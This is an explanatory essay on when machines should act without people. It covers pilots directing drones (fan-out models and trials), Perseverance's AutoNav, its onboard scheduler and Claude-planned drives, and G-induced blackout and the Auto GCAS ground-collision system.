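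The Pilot's Associate was an early attempt to replace the second person with software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the programme with the US Air Force from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s. It combined several expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from specialists) to assess threats, check the aircraft's condition and plan routes and tactics. Another program inferred what the pilot was trying to do and selected what to display. The pilot could accept or ignore the advice. The programme produced demonstrations, but no fighter entered service with the full system.

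Designers of the F-35 concentrated on an earlier step, interpreting the sensor data. The radar, the infrared cameras, the receivers that pick up enemy radar and the data link from other aircraft may all report the same target. Sensor fusion software compares the reported positions and movements, matches the reports that belong together and merges them into one track. The pilot sees one symbol instead of having to compare several displays from memory. The helmet also shows a view in every direction around the aircraft.

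Fusion therefore reduces the demands on the pilot's attention without choosing what to do. In the four-step model of Parasuraman and colleagues, it automates acquiring and analysing information, whereas the Pilot's Associate also helped choose an action. If fusion brings the pilot's workload within limits, workload is no reason to let the aircraft make tactical decisions as well.

Automation doesn't always reduce workload, however. Zacharias collected findings from the 1980s and 1990s in *Autonomous Horizons*, a presentation he gave as the US Air Force's chief scientist. Pilots reported that their workload with automation was the same or higher in the critical phases of flight. Starting the automation when people were already busy added to their workload, and their decisions to use it had little to do with how busy they were.

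The National Research Council, by contrast, credits automation with significantly reducing helicopter pilots' workload. Its examples include systems that regulate rotor speed, hold altitude and steady the aircraft. This may be because these systems take over a continuous task and need few instructions, whereas a flight computer may need reprogramming just when the plan changes. Automation reduces workload only if it removes more work than instructing it adds.

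### How many machines one person can direct

The same trade-off limits how many drones a pilot can direct. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to deal with it. The share of the person's time that one robot takes up is

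interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time).

The fan-out is one divided by that share:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a drone can be left alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 15 seconds of attention, it takes up 15/75, or a fifth, of a person's time, so one person can direct five drones (the fan-out). Under teleoperation the neglect time is close to zero, so the fan-out is about one, and a pilot who is also flying a fighter can't give even one drone that much attention. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* describes flying a drone by hand on top of a fighter pilot's other work as next to impossible.

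Five is an upper limit that real operators rarely reach. It leaves the pilot no time for anything but the drones, so a pilot who needs 60% of their time for their own aircraft could direct only two. Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of drones, because the pilot has to recall where each one is and what it was doing. If this adds 5 seconds per visit, the fan-out falls from five to four. If the pilot also distrusts the drones and checks each after 30 seconds, it falls to 2.5. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that more robots don't always help, since two targets need no more than two robots, and robots in a crowded space get in each other's way.

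The formula also assumes that the drones need the pilot one at a time, in a regular rotation. If the times vary randomly around the same averages, two drones will sometimes need the pilot at the same time. Under a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times, on average about 3.2 of the five drones are working unattended, instead of four, and one is waiting for the pilot. Adding a sixth drone raises the 3.2 only to 3.5.

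*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* nevertheless reports simulations in which the maximum team size is at or above the fan-out. A possible reason is that the operator still has time to spare. In the queueing example, the pilot is idle about 20% of the time with five drones, so a sixth still adds something, although every drone waits longer. Waiting may be harmless for a robot surveying a field, but it is dangerous for a drone under fire.

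Experiments with people are less encouraging. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) compared a new model with the two most common ones and found that both older models overestimated how many robots people could manage. According to the paper, a robot's ability sets only the upper limit, and people manage fewer robots the more they misjudge that ability. Better software may therefore add little until pilots learn how far they can rely on it.

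### Trials with pilots

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, one of the US Air Force's new uncrewed combat aircraft, in flight. The pilot gave broad orders and the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reports that the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or simulated combat tasks the drone performed.

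The flight followed several similar trials. In February 2026 an F-22 pilot ordered an MQ-20 drone to fly patrols, move its waypoints and take on simulated threats, according to AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026). In a test in late 2025, the pilot had used a tablet. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a vice-president of General Atomics, which makes the MQ-20, admitted that it is hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and working its weapons. In another 2026 trial, a pilot directed an MQ-20 from a parked F-35, according to Airforce Technology's *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo*.

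Each of these trials paired one pilot with one drone, and none of the reports includes workload measurements. The trials are good evidence that a drone can act on broad orders from a cockpit, but they didn't test whether a pilot can direct several drones.

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator and had them direct four drones by tablet to destroy air defences. The system combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score for each of five possible targets, some of which were decoys. In half the missions, fishing boats also turned hostile and the participants had to steer around them.

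Participants identified targets more accurately when the scores were mostly reliable or started out that way. They could check a doubtful score by looking at each drone's own data, which increases the interaction time used to calculate fan-out. Higher NASA-TLX ratings were associated with worse target identification in only one of the four missions, and Scielzo and Lin concede that the boats may not have been demanding enough. They also lost much of the wrist-sensor data, partly because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless signal. Since everyone had four drones in every mission, the experiment can't show whether two would have been easier.

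Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) varied the number of drones in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*. Five military helicopter pilots assigned tasks to between one and seven drones in a simulator, without having to fly the helicopter. They were occasionally told to look at a particular drone, and cameras measured how long their eyes took to find it. The median was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four and 0.67 with seven.

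Shillig and colleagues had expected pilots to keep track of five to seven drones, but concluded that the limit was much lower because performance dropped after two. That conclusion seems too strong, since none of the differences was statistically significant and the result for four drones was nearly as good as for two. Times varied more with six or seven drones, as pilots sometimes looked first at the wrong one, and this is clearer evidence of difficulty.

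One unreliable drone could also make a pilot suspicious of the rest and lead them to check every drone more often. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light* describes an Air Force simulator study in which experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, so training may limit this effect.

The most encouraging evidence comes from DARPA trials in which one commander directed a swarm without also having to fly a fighter. IEEE Spectrum reports that only 3% of the workload estimates showed the commander overloaded, usually while creating several new tactics or checking which vehicles were ready to launch. The researchers suggested that the number of robots may matter less than earlier theories implied. A swarm commander can give one order to a whole group, whereas the older fan-out models assume that a person deals with one robot at a time. *A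 Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) criticises that restriction.

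## The argument from distance: rovers that cannot be steered from Earth

A person can be quick enough for a task, with attention to spare, and still be too far away to do it. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second, and no better equipment can make them faster. Mars is on average about 225 million km from Earth, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs NASA's Mars rovers. At that distance the signal delay each way is

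225,000,000 km ÷ 300,000 km/s = 750 s = 12.5 minutes.

It ranges from about 4 to 21 minutes as the two planets move around the Sun.

A driver on Earth would have to wait for a picture to arrive and then for a command to travel back. At the average distance between Earth and Mars, this takes at least 25 minutes. The Perseverance rover, which landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021, has a top speed of 4.2 cm/s. At that speed it would travel 63 m during the delay, so it could hit a rock that was 60 m away when its camera took the picture.

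The driver could instead move the rover one step at a time and wait for a new picture after each. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, reports that Perseverance drove 411.7 m on 19 June 2025, a record at the time for a single sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours 40 minutes). If the rover moved in one-metre steps and each required a 25-minute exchange with Earth, the same drive would take 412 × 25 = 10,300 minutes, or about seven days of unbroken contact.

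One-metre steps overstate the delay, because people can see further than that in the rover's pictures. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) reports that rover planners, the engineers who lay out the drives, typically direct up to the first 30 m themselves. In 30-metre steps, the drive needs only 14 exchanges, or just under six hours of waiting. The driving itself adds more than four hours, so a team with unbroken contact could finish in about three sols. In practice the team is in contact with the rover only a few times a day, which delays the drive more than the signal's travel time does.

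### A few contacts a day

Operators usually send commands once each Martian day, directly from NASA's network of large dish antennas to the rover. Pictures and other data come back through spacecraft orbiting Mars, which can relay them much faster than the direct link but only while passing overhead. *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020) describes this arrangement. The rover generally has to stand still during these passes, and the most important one brings planners the pictures they need for the next day's drive.

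A sol is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth, so the rover's afternoon comes later each day in California and returns to the same hour after about five weeks. On what the team calls restricted sols, the data arrive too late for the day shift. During these periods, planners who need to see where the rover stopped can plan a drive only every other day. The team also works five days a week, so Friday's plan usually has to cover three sols.

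If people had to choose every metre of the path, the 411.7 m drive would take 14 sols at 30 m per command cycle. They can sometimes direct longer drives when the ground is easy to see. As of December 2025, the furthest Perseverance had driven in one sol by following a path set on Earth was 93 m. At that rate, the drive would take five sols. Curiosity, which landed in 2012 and relies much more on human planners, typically drove about 28 m in a sol.

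### Landing

A rover can wait for instructions because it is safe while parked, but a spacecraft falling through the atmosphere cannot. The descent to the surface of Mars takes about seven minutes. At the average distance between Earth and Mars, the signal that the descent has begun reaches Earth more than five minutes after the rover has landed or crashed.

Landing therefore meets both conditions for needing a machine in control, because people on Earth can't respond in time and can't slow the descent enough for the spacecraft to wait for advice. Much of the landing is still automation, because engineers can set in advance the conditions for opening the parachute or firing the engines. Choosing where to touch down takes more judgment, since nobody knows beforehand exactly where the spacecraft will be as it descends under its parachute. Perseverance worked out its position by comparing pictures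 of the ground with a stored map, then steered to safe ground a few kilometres from the ancient river delta that scientists wanted to visit.

### How AutoNav picks a path

Planners mark waypoints up to about 120 m apart, and AutoNav finds a route from one to the next. It repeats the same cycle roughly once per metre.

The cycle starts with a pair of pictures from two cameras side by side on the mast. Software finds the same patch of ground in both pictures and measures how many pixels it has shifted between them. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so the distance is

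distance = focal length × camera spacing / shift,

with the focal length and the shift both in pixels. Suppose the focal length is 600 pixels and the cameras are 0.4 m apart. A shift of 24 pixels puts the patch at 10 m, and a shift of 12 pixels at 20 m. An error of one pixel changes the first distance by about 0.4 m and the second by about 1.8 m, so the rover measures nearby ground much better than distant ground. Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* gives AutoNav's reach as about 50 feet, or 15 m.

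The rover also has to work out how far it has moved. Counting wheel turns is unreliable because wheels slip. Visual odometry instead picks out features such as small stones, finds them again in the next pair of pictures, and calculates the rover's movement from how their positions have changed. If the wheels have turned far enough to cover 1 m but the pictures show the rover moved only 0.7 m, the slip is 30%. Perseverance has used visual odometry for over 99% of its driving, with a success rate of 99.83%.

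The rover knows how it has moved, so it can add each new set of measurements to one map, which stores a height for every small square of ground. The software then ranks hundreds of candidate paths across this map by how well they lead towards the goal. Checking all of them would take too long, so it starts with the most promising ones. According to *MLNav* (2022), the search can stop once it has found at least one safe path and made a set number of checks. The rover may therefore miss a better path lower down the list.

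The check, called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), determines whether the rover would tilt too far or scrape its belly. Predicting exactly where six wheels on a jointed suspension will rest takes an old processor a long time, so ACE instead draws a box around the area where each wheel might be and finds the highest and lowest ground in it. Suppose two opposite wheels are 2.5 m apart, with ground between 5 and 20 cm high in the left box and between −10 and 0 cm in the right. The greatest possible height difference is 30 cm, a tilt of about 7 degrees, and the smallest is 5 cm, or about 1 degree. The path passes only if the worst case is within limits, so the rover sometimes rejects ground it could have crossed.

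Two sources of error make the boxes less reliable. The rover may slip sideways, so AutoNav enlarges the boxes on slopes and further along each path. The cameras' measurements of ground height may also be wrong. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018), which describes tests of ACE on two rovers in JPL's outdoor yard, suggests adding a small margin to every height. A 3 cm margin raises the worst tilt in the example to about 8 degrees.

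*MLNav* and *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) propose speeding up the search by using machine learning to rank the paths, but both leave the safety check to ACE. A poor ranking can slow the search or lead to a longer path, but it can't make the rover accept a path that ACE has rejected.

ACE assesses only the shape of the ground. Soft sand can look as flat as bedrock, so planners mark suspected sand traps and other dangers as keep-out zones. If AutoNav finds no safe path, the rover stops and people have to solve the problem, as has happened on some terrain that the software could not handle.

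### Thinking while driving

Curiosity has most of the same abilities, but it has to stop to use them. Its one working processor spends about half its time on general housekeeping, and looking for obstacles means taking several pictures, processing them and only then moving on, often by less than a metre. McHenry and colleagues give its average speeds:

| What Curiosity does while driving | Average speed |
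|---|---|
| Follows a path without visual odometry or obstacle avoidance | about 103 m/h |
| Uses visual odometry | 46 m/h |
| Avoids obstacles | 15.7 m/h |
| Does both | 11.3 m/h |

At 11.3 m/h, Curiosity would cover about 45 m in four hours. A planner with good pictures could send it further, so the team had little reason to use the full system except where nobody could see the ground. Even so, Curiosity's pause of about two minutes per step is much shorter than a 25-minute exchange with Earth.

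Perseverance has a second computer for processing images, with a chip whose circuits JPL configured to match pictures and track features. While the rover drives, this computer processes the latest pictures and the main computer looks for the next path. Engineers call this "thinking while driving". Without it, Perseverance would drive at less than half its present speed, according to McHenry and colleagues. The wheel motors now limit its speed more than the computers do.

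Because of this overlap, AutoNav has to choose the next step before the current one is finished, so it plans from the rover's predicted position. By the time the rover carries out a step, the newest pictures in the map are two steps old. If the rover slips on the way, the predicted position will be wrong. AutoNav therefore checks the chosen step again just before carrying it out, using a more recent estimate of the rover's position.

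### Earlier rovers

Every NASA rover has had some ability to drive itself. Rankin and colleagues compared their equipment and the greatest distance each had covered in any 31 sols up to April 2022:

| Rover | Landed | Processor | Image points per step | Pause per step | Most driven in 31 sols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sojourner | 1997 | 2 MHz | 20 | Unknown | 69 m |
| Spirit | 2004 | 20 MHz | 10,000–50,000 | About 2 minutes | 1,726 m |
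| Opportunity | 2004 | 20 MHz | 10,000–50,000 | About 2 minutes | 1,906 m |
| Curiosity | 2012 | 133 MHz | 40,000–200,000 | About 2 minutes | 1,553 m |
| Perseverance | 2021 | Two at 133 MHz, plus the image chip | 240,000–1,200,000 | Usually none unless steering | 5,063 m |

Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity used autonomous navigation for less than 7% of their driving, mostly to extend drives that people had planned. China's Zhurong rover, which landed in May 2021, used a similar method. Over roughly its first kilometre, it drove up to about 20 m a sol and covered more than 40% of the distance autonomously.

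Perseverance's 5,063 m came from a campaign in March and April 2022 to reach the delta quickly, and AutoNav planned 94.8% of it. Better software explains only part of the difference from earlier rovers. The team also cut back scientific work, cancelled some midday radio passes and chose a 4.8 km route around a field of sand ripples. The straight route was only 2.4 km, but it would have been slower because AutoNav would have had trouble with the rocks and sand. The team's choice of route may have saved more time than any single choice the rover made.

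Planners could never schedule more than four and a quarter hours of driving in a sol during that campaign, because the motors have to warm up in the morning and the low afternoon Sun spoils the pictures. Radio passes limited 14 of the 24 drives, and the Sun limited another eight. Only one drive ended because AutoNav could not find a safe path.

### How much of the driving is autonomous

By sol 1710, in December 2025, Perseverance had driven over 42.3 km. Maimone and colleagues divide the distance by drive mode:

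| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Maps the ground and steers around obstacles and keep-out zones | 31,857 m | 75.3% | 92.7 m/h |
| Guarded | Maps the ground and follows a path from Earth, but stops at an obstacle | 257 m | 0.6% | 91.3 m/h |
| Unguarded | Follows a path from Earth and ignores any obstacles in its pictures | 9,911 m | 23.4% | 82.5 m/h |

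Operators had not yet used another mode, which would avoid only the keep-out zones.

Perseverance drives slightly faster when it chooses its own path than when it follows one from Earth, whereas Curiosity is about nine times slower with its full system on. The table doesn't explain why Perseverance's rates differ, but planners may use unguarded driving for awkward manoeuvres that are slow in any mode.

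The paper's text also puts the autonomous share at over 90%, but its table gives 75.3%. Maimone and colleagues do not explain the gap, but other accounts suggest that the higher figure includes ground that AutoNav assessed while the rover followed a path planned by humans. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that the rover drove more than 90% of its distance "using AutoNav to evaluate the terrain". Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, similarly write that AutoNav had been used to "evaluate" 88% of the first 17.7 km. On the record drive in June 2025, the rover mapped the ground for all 411 m but chose its own path for 403 m.

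If that explanation is right, the rover assessed about 6 km of ground without choosing where to go. The 75% figure is a better measure of whether the machine picks its own actions, and it is still more than ten times the share on earlier NASA rovers.

### Keeping track of position

Visual odometry measures each step well, but its small errors add up over a long drive. The keep-out zones are fixed to a map made from orbit, so the less certain a rover's position is, the further it has to stay from them. Suppose a safe corridor between two zones is 40 m wide, and the rover could be up to 15 m to either side of its estimated position. The rover is certain to be inside the corridor only if its estimated position is within the middle 10 m. If the uncertainty grows to 20 m, that usable width shrinks to zero.

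On the third day of a weekend plan in 2022, after about 470 m of driving, the rover had to pass between two crater rims that planners had marked as keep-out zones. Its position estimate had become so uncertain that it couldn't find a path guaranteed to miss both, so it stopped. The planners had expected this. They compared new pictures with the orbital map, corrected the estimate, and sent the rover through.

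Later in the same campaign, Perseverance drove 699.9 m over three sols without planners seeing where the previous day's drive had ended. The rover stored the number of the leg it had reached. Each day the planners resent the whole list of waypoints with more added at the end, and the rover continued from the stored leg. This worked around the late arrival of data on restricted sols, but the error in the rover's position kept growing until people could correct it.

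In February 2026 the rover began to make this correction itself. At the end of a 159 m drive it took five pairs of pictures, turned them into an overhead view, and matched it with an orbital map that operators had sent in December. Maimone and colleagues report a second success two weeks later. Once the rover has located itself, the safe corridors widen again, and the team hopes to plan drives of a kilometre or more.

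The matching runs on a commercial Snapdragon processor that the rover carried for communicating with its helicopter, Ingenuity. The processor is more than 20 times as fast as the main computers, but its memory has no protection against radiation, and engineers found at least 46 bits that could not reliably hold their value. New software avoids the bad memory, and the rover runs the calculation more than once, accepting a position only if two answers agree, normally to within 10 cm. In the first full test, one attempt failed and the next two gave identical results.

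### The Onboard Planner

The hours in the drive-mode table add up to about 467, so Perseverance had spent only about 1% of its time on Mars driving in those modes. It spent the rest on science, communication, heating, recharging and sleep. For more than two years, operators on Earth fixed the times of these activities in advance. Since 5 October 2023, software on the rover called the Onboard Planner has set the times.

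A fixed timetable wastes energy because nobody knows exactly how long an activity will take. While awake, the rover uses more power than it generates, so it sleeps for part of the day to save its battery. If operators allow an hour each for three tasks that usually take 40 minutes, the rover stays awake for three hours even if it is busy for only two. Reich and Chien (2025) explain in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that the planner can start each task as soon as the previous one finishes and let the rover sleep when all the work is done. The tasks also share their spare time. A task that overruns by half an hour would exceed its 20-minute margin in the fixed timetable, but the planner has an hour of margin for all three.

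Heating is another source of waste. Motors and instruments must be warm before the rover uses them, and they take longer to warm up in the morning cold. Operators had to allow for the coldest likely conditions. With the planner in control, the rover can start heating later if it is already warmer than expected, or heat once for two activities in the same part of the rover.

The planner makes a new schedule when operators' instructions take effect, when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails or is cancelled, or when one ends much earlier or later than expected. It also reschedules on a timer, about once an hour while the rover is awake. This is difficult on the rover's old processor, which has about one-fiftieth the computing power of a modern phone. To save time, the planner places activities one at a time and never goes back to move those it has already placed. A simpler program runs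 once a second and shifts start times slightly when that is enough.

JPL handed over this control carefully. The software was in development for about seven years before it went into use. Rescheduling creates far too many possible days to test them all, so engineers tested the software's functions one by one. They also converted real plans from about 500 sols of earlier operations and ran them through the new system.

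*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols, including 17.4 km of driving and eight rock cores. Problems had never forced the team to return to the old timetables. A later talk with the same title (Chien, 2026) gives totals of more than 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025.

The best available measure of the planner's benefit comes from optional activities, which the rover carries out only if it has energy and time left. Over more than 300 sols, 96% of these activities succeeded, adding about 7.7% to the work operators had directly requested. Chien calls this analysis informal. The analysis doesn't show what the rover would have done over the same period under a fixed timetable, and operators might have fitted in some of the extra work on another day. The planner may also save whole sols that the rover would otherwise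 have spent recharging, which the 7.7% leaves out. In *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) write that idle time has fallen "significantly". All of these assessments come from people involved in the project.

Distance is a good reason for this kind of autonomy, even though no collision is at stake. Someone standing beside the rover could see that a task had finished early and put it to sleep. By the time operators on Earth learn this, the rover has usually wasted energy by staying awake.

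### Routes planned by a generative model

In December 2025, JPL used a generative AI model on Earth to choose the waypoints for two rover drives, which human planners normally set. The model, one of Anthropic's Claude models, could interpret images as well as text. It analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and drew a continuous path with waypoints.

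Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a detailed simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December. The rover still used AutoNav as it drove. JPL's animation of the second drive includes the alternative paths that the rover considered between waypoints.

Claude planned the drives on Earth before the rover set off, so the signal delay remained. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the distance to Mars as 362 million km, so the commands took about 20 minutes to arrive, as a human plan would have. The model still worked from orbital pictures, and AutoNav still had to deal with whatever the pictures did not show.

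The model can lighten the planners' work, which Anthropic describes as painstaking and time-consuming. JPL has reason to want this help, because 25 people left the team that operates the rover's wheels, arm and drill between September 2024 and December 2025, and JPL replaced only 40% of them because of budget cuts. Two successful drives are too few to show how often the model would make a serious mistake, or how much checking people could safely give up.

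### The distance record

On 11 October 2026 Perseverance's total distance reached 45.22 km, passing Opportunity's 45.16 km to become the longest drive by any vehicle on another world. It took five and a half years to get there, whereas Opportunity took almost 15. In JPL's announcement Mark Maimone, a deputy leader of the robotic operations team, credited the rover's ability to make "its own decisions about the path". He also said the newest software lets it check its position against orbital maps during a drive. Glare from a low Sun still limits driving, and the team often has to park the rover by mid-afternoon if it is heading towards the Sun.

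Opportunity's record complicates the argument from distance. Opportunity drove 45 km on Mars, yet it and Spirit used autonomous navigation for only about 5% of their driving, so a rover can travel far with people choosing most of its path. The signal delay rules out real-time steering from Earth, but a mission can work around the delay by moving more slowly. The two rovers' total distances are hard to compare directly because their scientific work, terrain and equipment also differed.

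Perseverance needed autonomy because its mission required faster driving. The engineers' reference plan had it drive 12 km in 85 sols, an average of about 141 m a sol. When McHenry and colleagues made the comparison, Curiosity's longest drive in a single sol was 142 m.

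## The argument from the pilot's body: acceleration, unconsciousness and endurance

Advocates of autonomy argue that a fighter pilot's body limits what the aircraft can do and sometimes causes its loss. A hard turn can drain blood from the pilot's brain, and a long or confusing flight can leave the pilot exhausted or wrong about which way is up.

Pilots measure acceleration in G, where 1 G is the pull of normal gravity. An aircraft in a level turn at speed v and n G flies a circle of radius

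v² / (g·√(n² − 1)),

where g is 9.8 m/s². At 250 m/s (900 km/h), a 4 G turn has a radius of about 1,650 m and a 9 G turn about 710 m. The tighter turn swings the nose through 20 degrees a second instead of 9, which can decide who gets to shoot first.

### Blood pressure in a turn

In a tight turn the pilot's head points towards the inside of the circle, so the blood sinks towards the feet. The heart has to push blood about 30 cm up to the brain. At 1 G, a column of blood that tall takes about 23 mmHg to support (mmHg is the usual unit of blood pressure), and the figure rises in proportion to G:

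pressure at the head = pressure at the heart − 23 × G.

If the pressure at the heart is 120 mmHg, the pressure at the head is 97 mmHg at 1 G, 28 at 4 G and 5 at 5 G. At 9 G the formula gives −87, so without help no blood would reach the brain. Balldin, in *Acceleration Effects on Fighter Pilots*, likewise says the brain's blood supply would nearly stop at about 5 G if the body did nothing to compensate.

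Sight usually fails before consciousness. The pressure inside the eye is about 20 mmHg, and blood can't enter once its pressure falls below that, which happens at about 4.3 G by the formula. When acceleration builds slowly, a relaxed person without special equipment typically notices dim or narrowed vision at about 4 G and loses sight completely about 1 G higher, although the first symptoms can appear anywhere between 2 and 7 G. The body responds by speeding up the heart and tightening blood vessels, but this takes 5 to 10 seconds. If acceleration rises quickly and stays high, the person can pass out with no visual warning.

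### How trained pilots reach 9 G

At 9 G, a pilot needs a blood pressure of about 227 mmHg at the heart to have even 20 mmHg at the head. Pilots combine several methods to reach this pressure. An anti-G suit has bladders that automatically inflate and squeeze the legs and abdomen, so less blood collects there. Pilots also learn to tense their muscles and strain against a closed throat for three or four seconds at a time, taking a quick breath between strains. This adds 3 to 4 G to their tolerance. A mask that forces air into the lungs raises the pressure in the chest and reduces the effort of straining.

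According to Balldin, most pilots with modern equipment and training can stay conscious at 9 G for extended periods. Large body movements are impossible at 8 G, but a pilot with a supported arm can still operate a well-designed stick at 12 G.

Straining against high G is exhausting. In one centrifuge experiment, trained volunteers alternated between 5 and 9 G every ten seconds until they were worn out or about to lose their sight. They lasted 74 seconds on average with suits and straining alone, and more than two minutes with pressure breathing. Tiredness, poor sleep, dehydration, a hangover and a long break from hard manoeuvres all lower tolerance, so a pilot may not be able to repeat safely a turn that was safe a few days earlier.

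*A century of anti-G straining maneuvers*, a review of pilots' physical training, puts the operational limit of the next generation of jets at about 9 G and attributes it to the pilot rather than the aircraft. The figures for how much more the aircraft could withstand are confidential. Air forces can protect pilots by forbidding the hardest turns, as they did with some aircraft in the 1920s, but a pilot who turns less sharply may lose the fight.

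### Loss of consciousness

Acceleration-induced loss of consciousness, or G-LOC, takes a few seconds to develop because the brain can work briefly without fresh blood. *The +Gz-induced loss of consciousness curve* reports that G-LOC occurs an average of 9.7 seconds after the start of a rapid rise above 5 G.

*The +Gz recovery of consciousness curve* (Whinnery, Forster and Rogers, 2014) analysed 760 episodes of unconsciousness in American military centrifuges. People were unconscious for an average of 10.4 seconds, with a range of 1 to 38 seconds, even though operators stopped the machine as soon as they saw someone pass out. The average was 8.3 seconds when acceleration fell by at least 1 G per second, and 13.6 seconds when it fell by less than 0.5 G per second.

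These times end at the first signs of waking, when the pilot still can't fly. Balldin describes a period of confusion at least as long as the unconsciousness, and *Physical Condition Does Not Affect Gravity-Induced Loss of Consciousness* warns that a pilot may make no purposeful movement for at least 30 seconds. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s loses 1.8 km of height in 10.4 seconds and 5.3 km in 30.

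The US Air Force blamed G-LOC for 18 fatal accidents between 1982 and 1990. *Analysis of mission and aircraft factors in G-induced loss of consciousness* (Lyons, Kraft and colleagues, 2004) counted 559 reported episodes between 1982 and 2002, or about 26 per million flights. In single-crew aircraft, 30% of the episodes ended in a crash, compared with 0.6% in trainers and other two-crew aircraft. Every crash, including those in two-crew aircraft, happened with only one person on board.

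A second person can take over if they stay conscious, so a lone pilot's blackout doesn't by itself show that a machine is needed. But the difference in crash rates is probably smaller than it looks, because an instructor will notice and report a student's blackout, while a pilot flying alone may not remember one. Balldin notes that people in centrifuges often deny having passed out until they see the video.

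Anonymous surveys suggest that many episodes of G-induced loss of consciousness go unreported. In *Incidence of G-Induced Loss of Consciousness and Almost Loss of Consciousness* (2017), a survey of Royal Air Force aircrew, 14.8% of 809 respondents reported at least one. The questionnaire went to 2,351 people, and those who had lost consciousness may have been more likely to answer. In *From G tolerance to physiological state monitoring* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues list lower figures of 8% for Chinese fighter pilots and 9% for Australian ones. They also point out that attention, judgment and reaction time can deteriorate while a pilot is still conscious.

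### Disorientation

A pilot can also be conscious and wrong about what the aircraft is doing. The inner ear senses rotation through fluid that lags behind when the head starts to turn. In a long, steady turn the fluid catches up and the feeling of turning fades, so a pilot in cloud may believe the wings are level. Levelling the wings then feels like a turn in the opposite direction.

Pilots can also mistake acceleration for tilt, because the inner ear responds similarly to both. If a jet speeds up at 0.5 G, the pilot feels the acceleration and gravity as a single force, tilted back by about 27 degrees. With no horizon in view, the pilot may feel the nose rising and push it down, towards the ground.

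The instruments show the aircraft's true attitude, but the pilot has to look at them and believe them. A pilot who feels perfectly level has no particular reason to check. In the experiment that Fitts and colleagues cited, the disoriented pilots reacted quickly only after someone had told them to look.

Unconsciousness, disorientation and distraction can all lead to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground. The US Air Force estimates that such crashes cause 75% of deaths in F-16s but 26% of aircraft losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The share of deaths is probably higher because pilots who don't know they are about to hit the ground don't eject, whereas a pilot whose engine fails has time to do so.

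### How Auto GCAS works

Auto GCAS, the system that takes over when a fighter is about to hit the ground, came out of nearly three decades of research by Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. It takes the aircraft's position from GPS and the height of the ground from a stored digital map. It runs in the background and repeats the same calculation throughout the flight.

The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, by rolling upright and pulling up. It compares this path with the terrain ahead and to the sides, calculates how much time is left before a recovery would come too late, and does nothing if there is plenty.

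Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s, 900 m above flat ground. It loses 125 m of height a second. If rolling upright takes 1.5 seconds, the jet drops about 190 m while it rolls, and a 5 G pull-up uses another 210 m. The recovery therefore needs about 400 m, which leaves 500 m, or about four seconds, before it must start.

The pilot may be diving on purpose, so taking over at once could interrupt a deliberate manoeuvre. Suppose alert pilots nearly always pull up with at least 1.5 seconds to spare. If the system waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain, at about 590 m, pilots who are awake will rarely notice it, and the aircraft will still clear the ground if the pilot is unconscious. After the pull-up, the system gives control back.

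Engineers ranked three design rules for the system: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose. If it came first, the system would be designed to pull up early and often, and pilots on low-level missions would switch it off. "Do no harm" comes first because a sudden pull-up on bad data could damage the aircraft or put it in the path of another.

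Test pilots checked for nuisance activations by flying low-level routes and mock attacks close to terrain and noting whether the system took over before they would have pulled up themselves. Waiting longer to take over leaves less room for error. In the example, a map that puts the ground 100 m too low uses up 0.8 of the 1.5 seconds.

Pilots can override Auto GCAS, according to Defence Blog. On the F-35A, which has had the system since 2019, it first prompts the pilot to act and takes control only if the pilot does not respond (Host, *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*).

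### Lives saved

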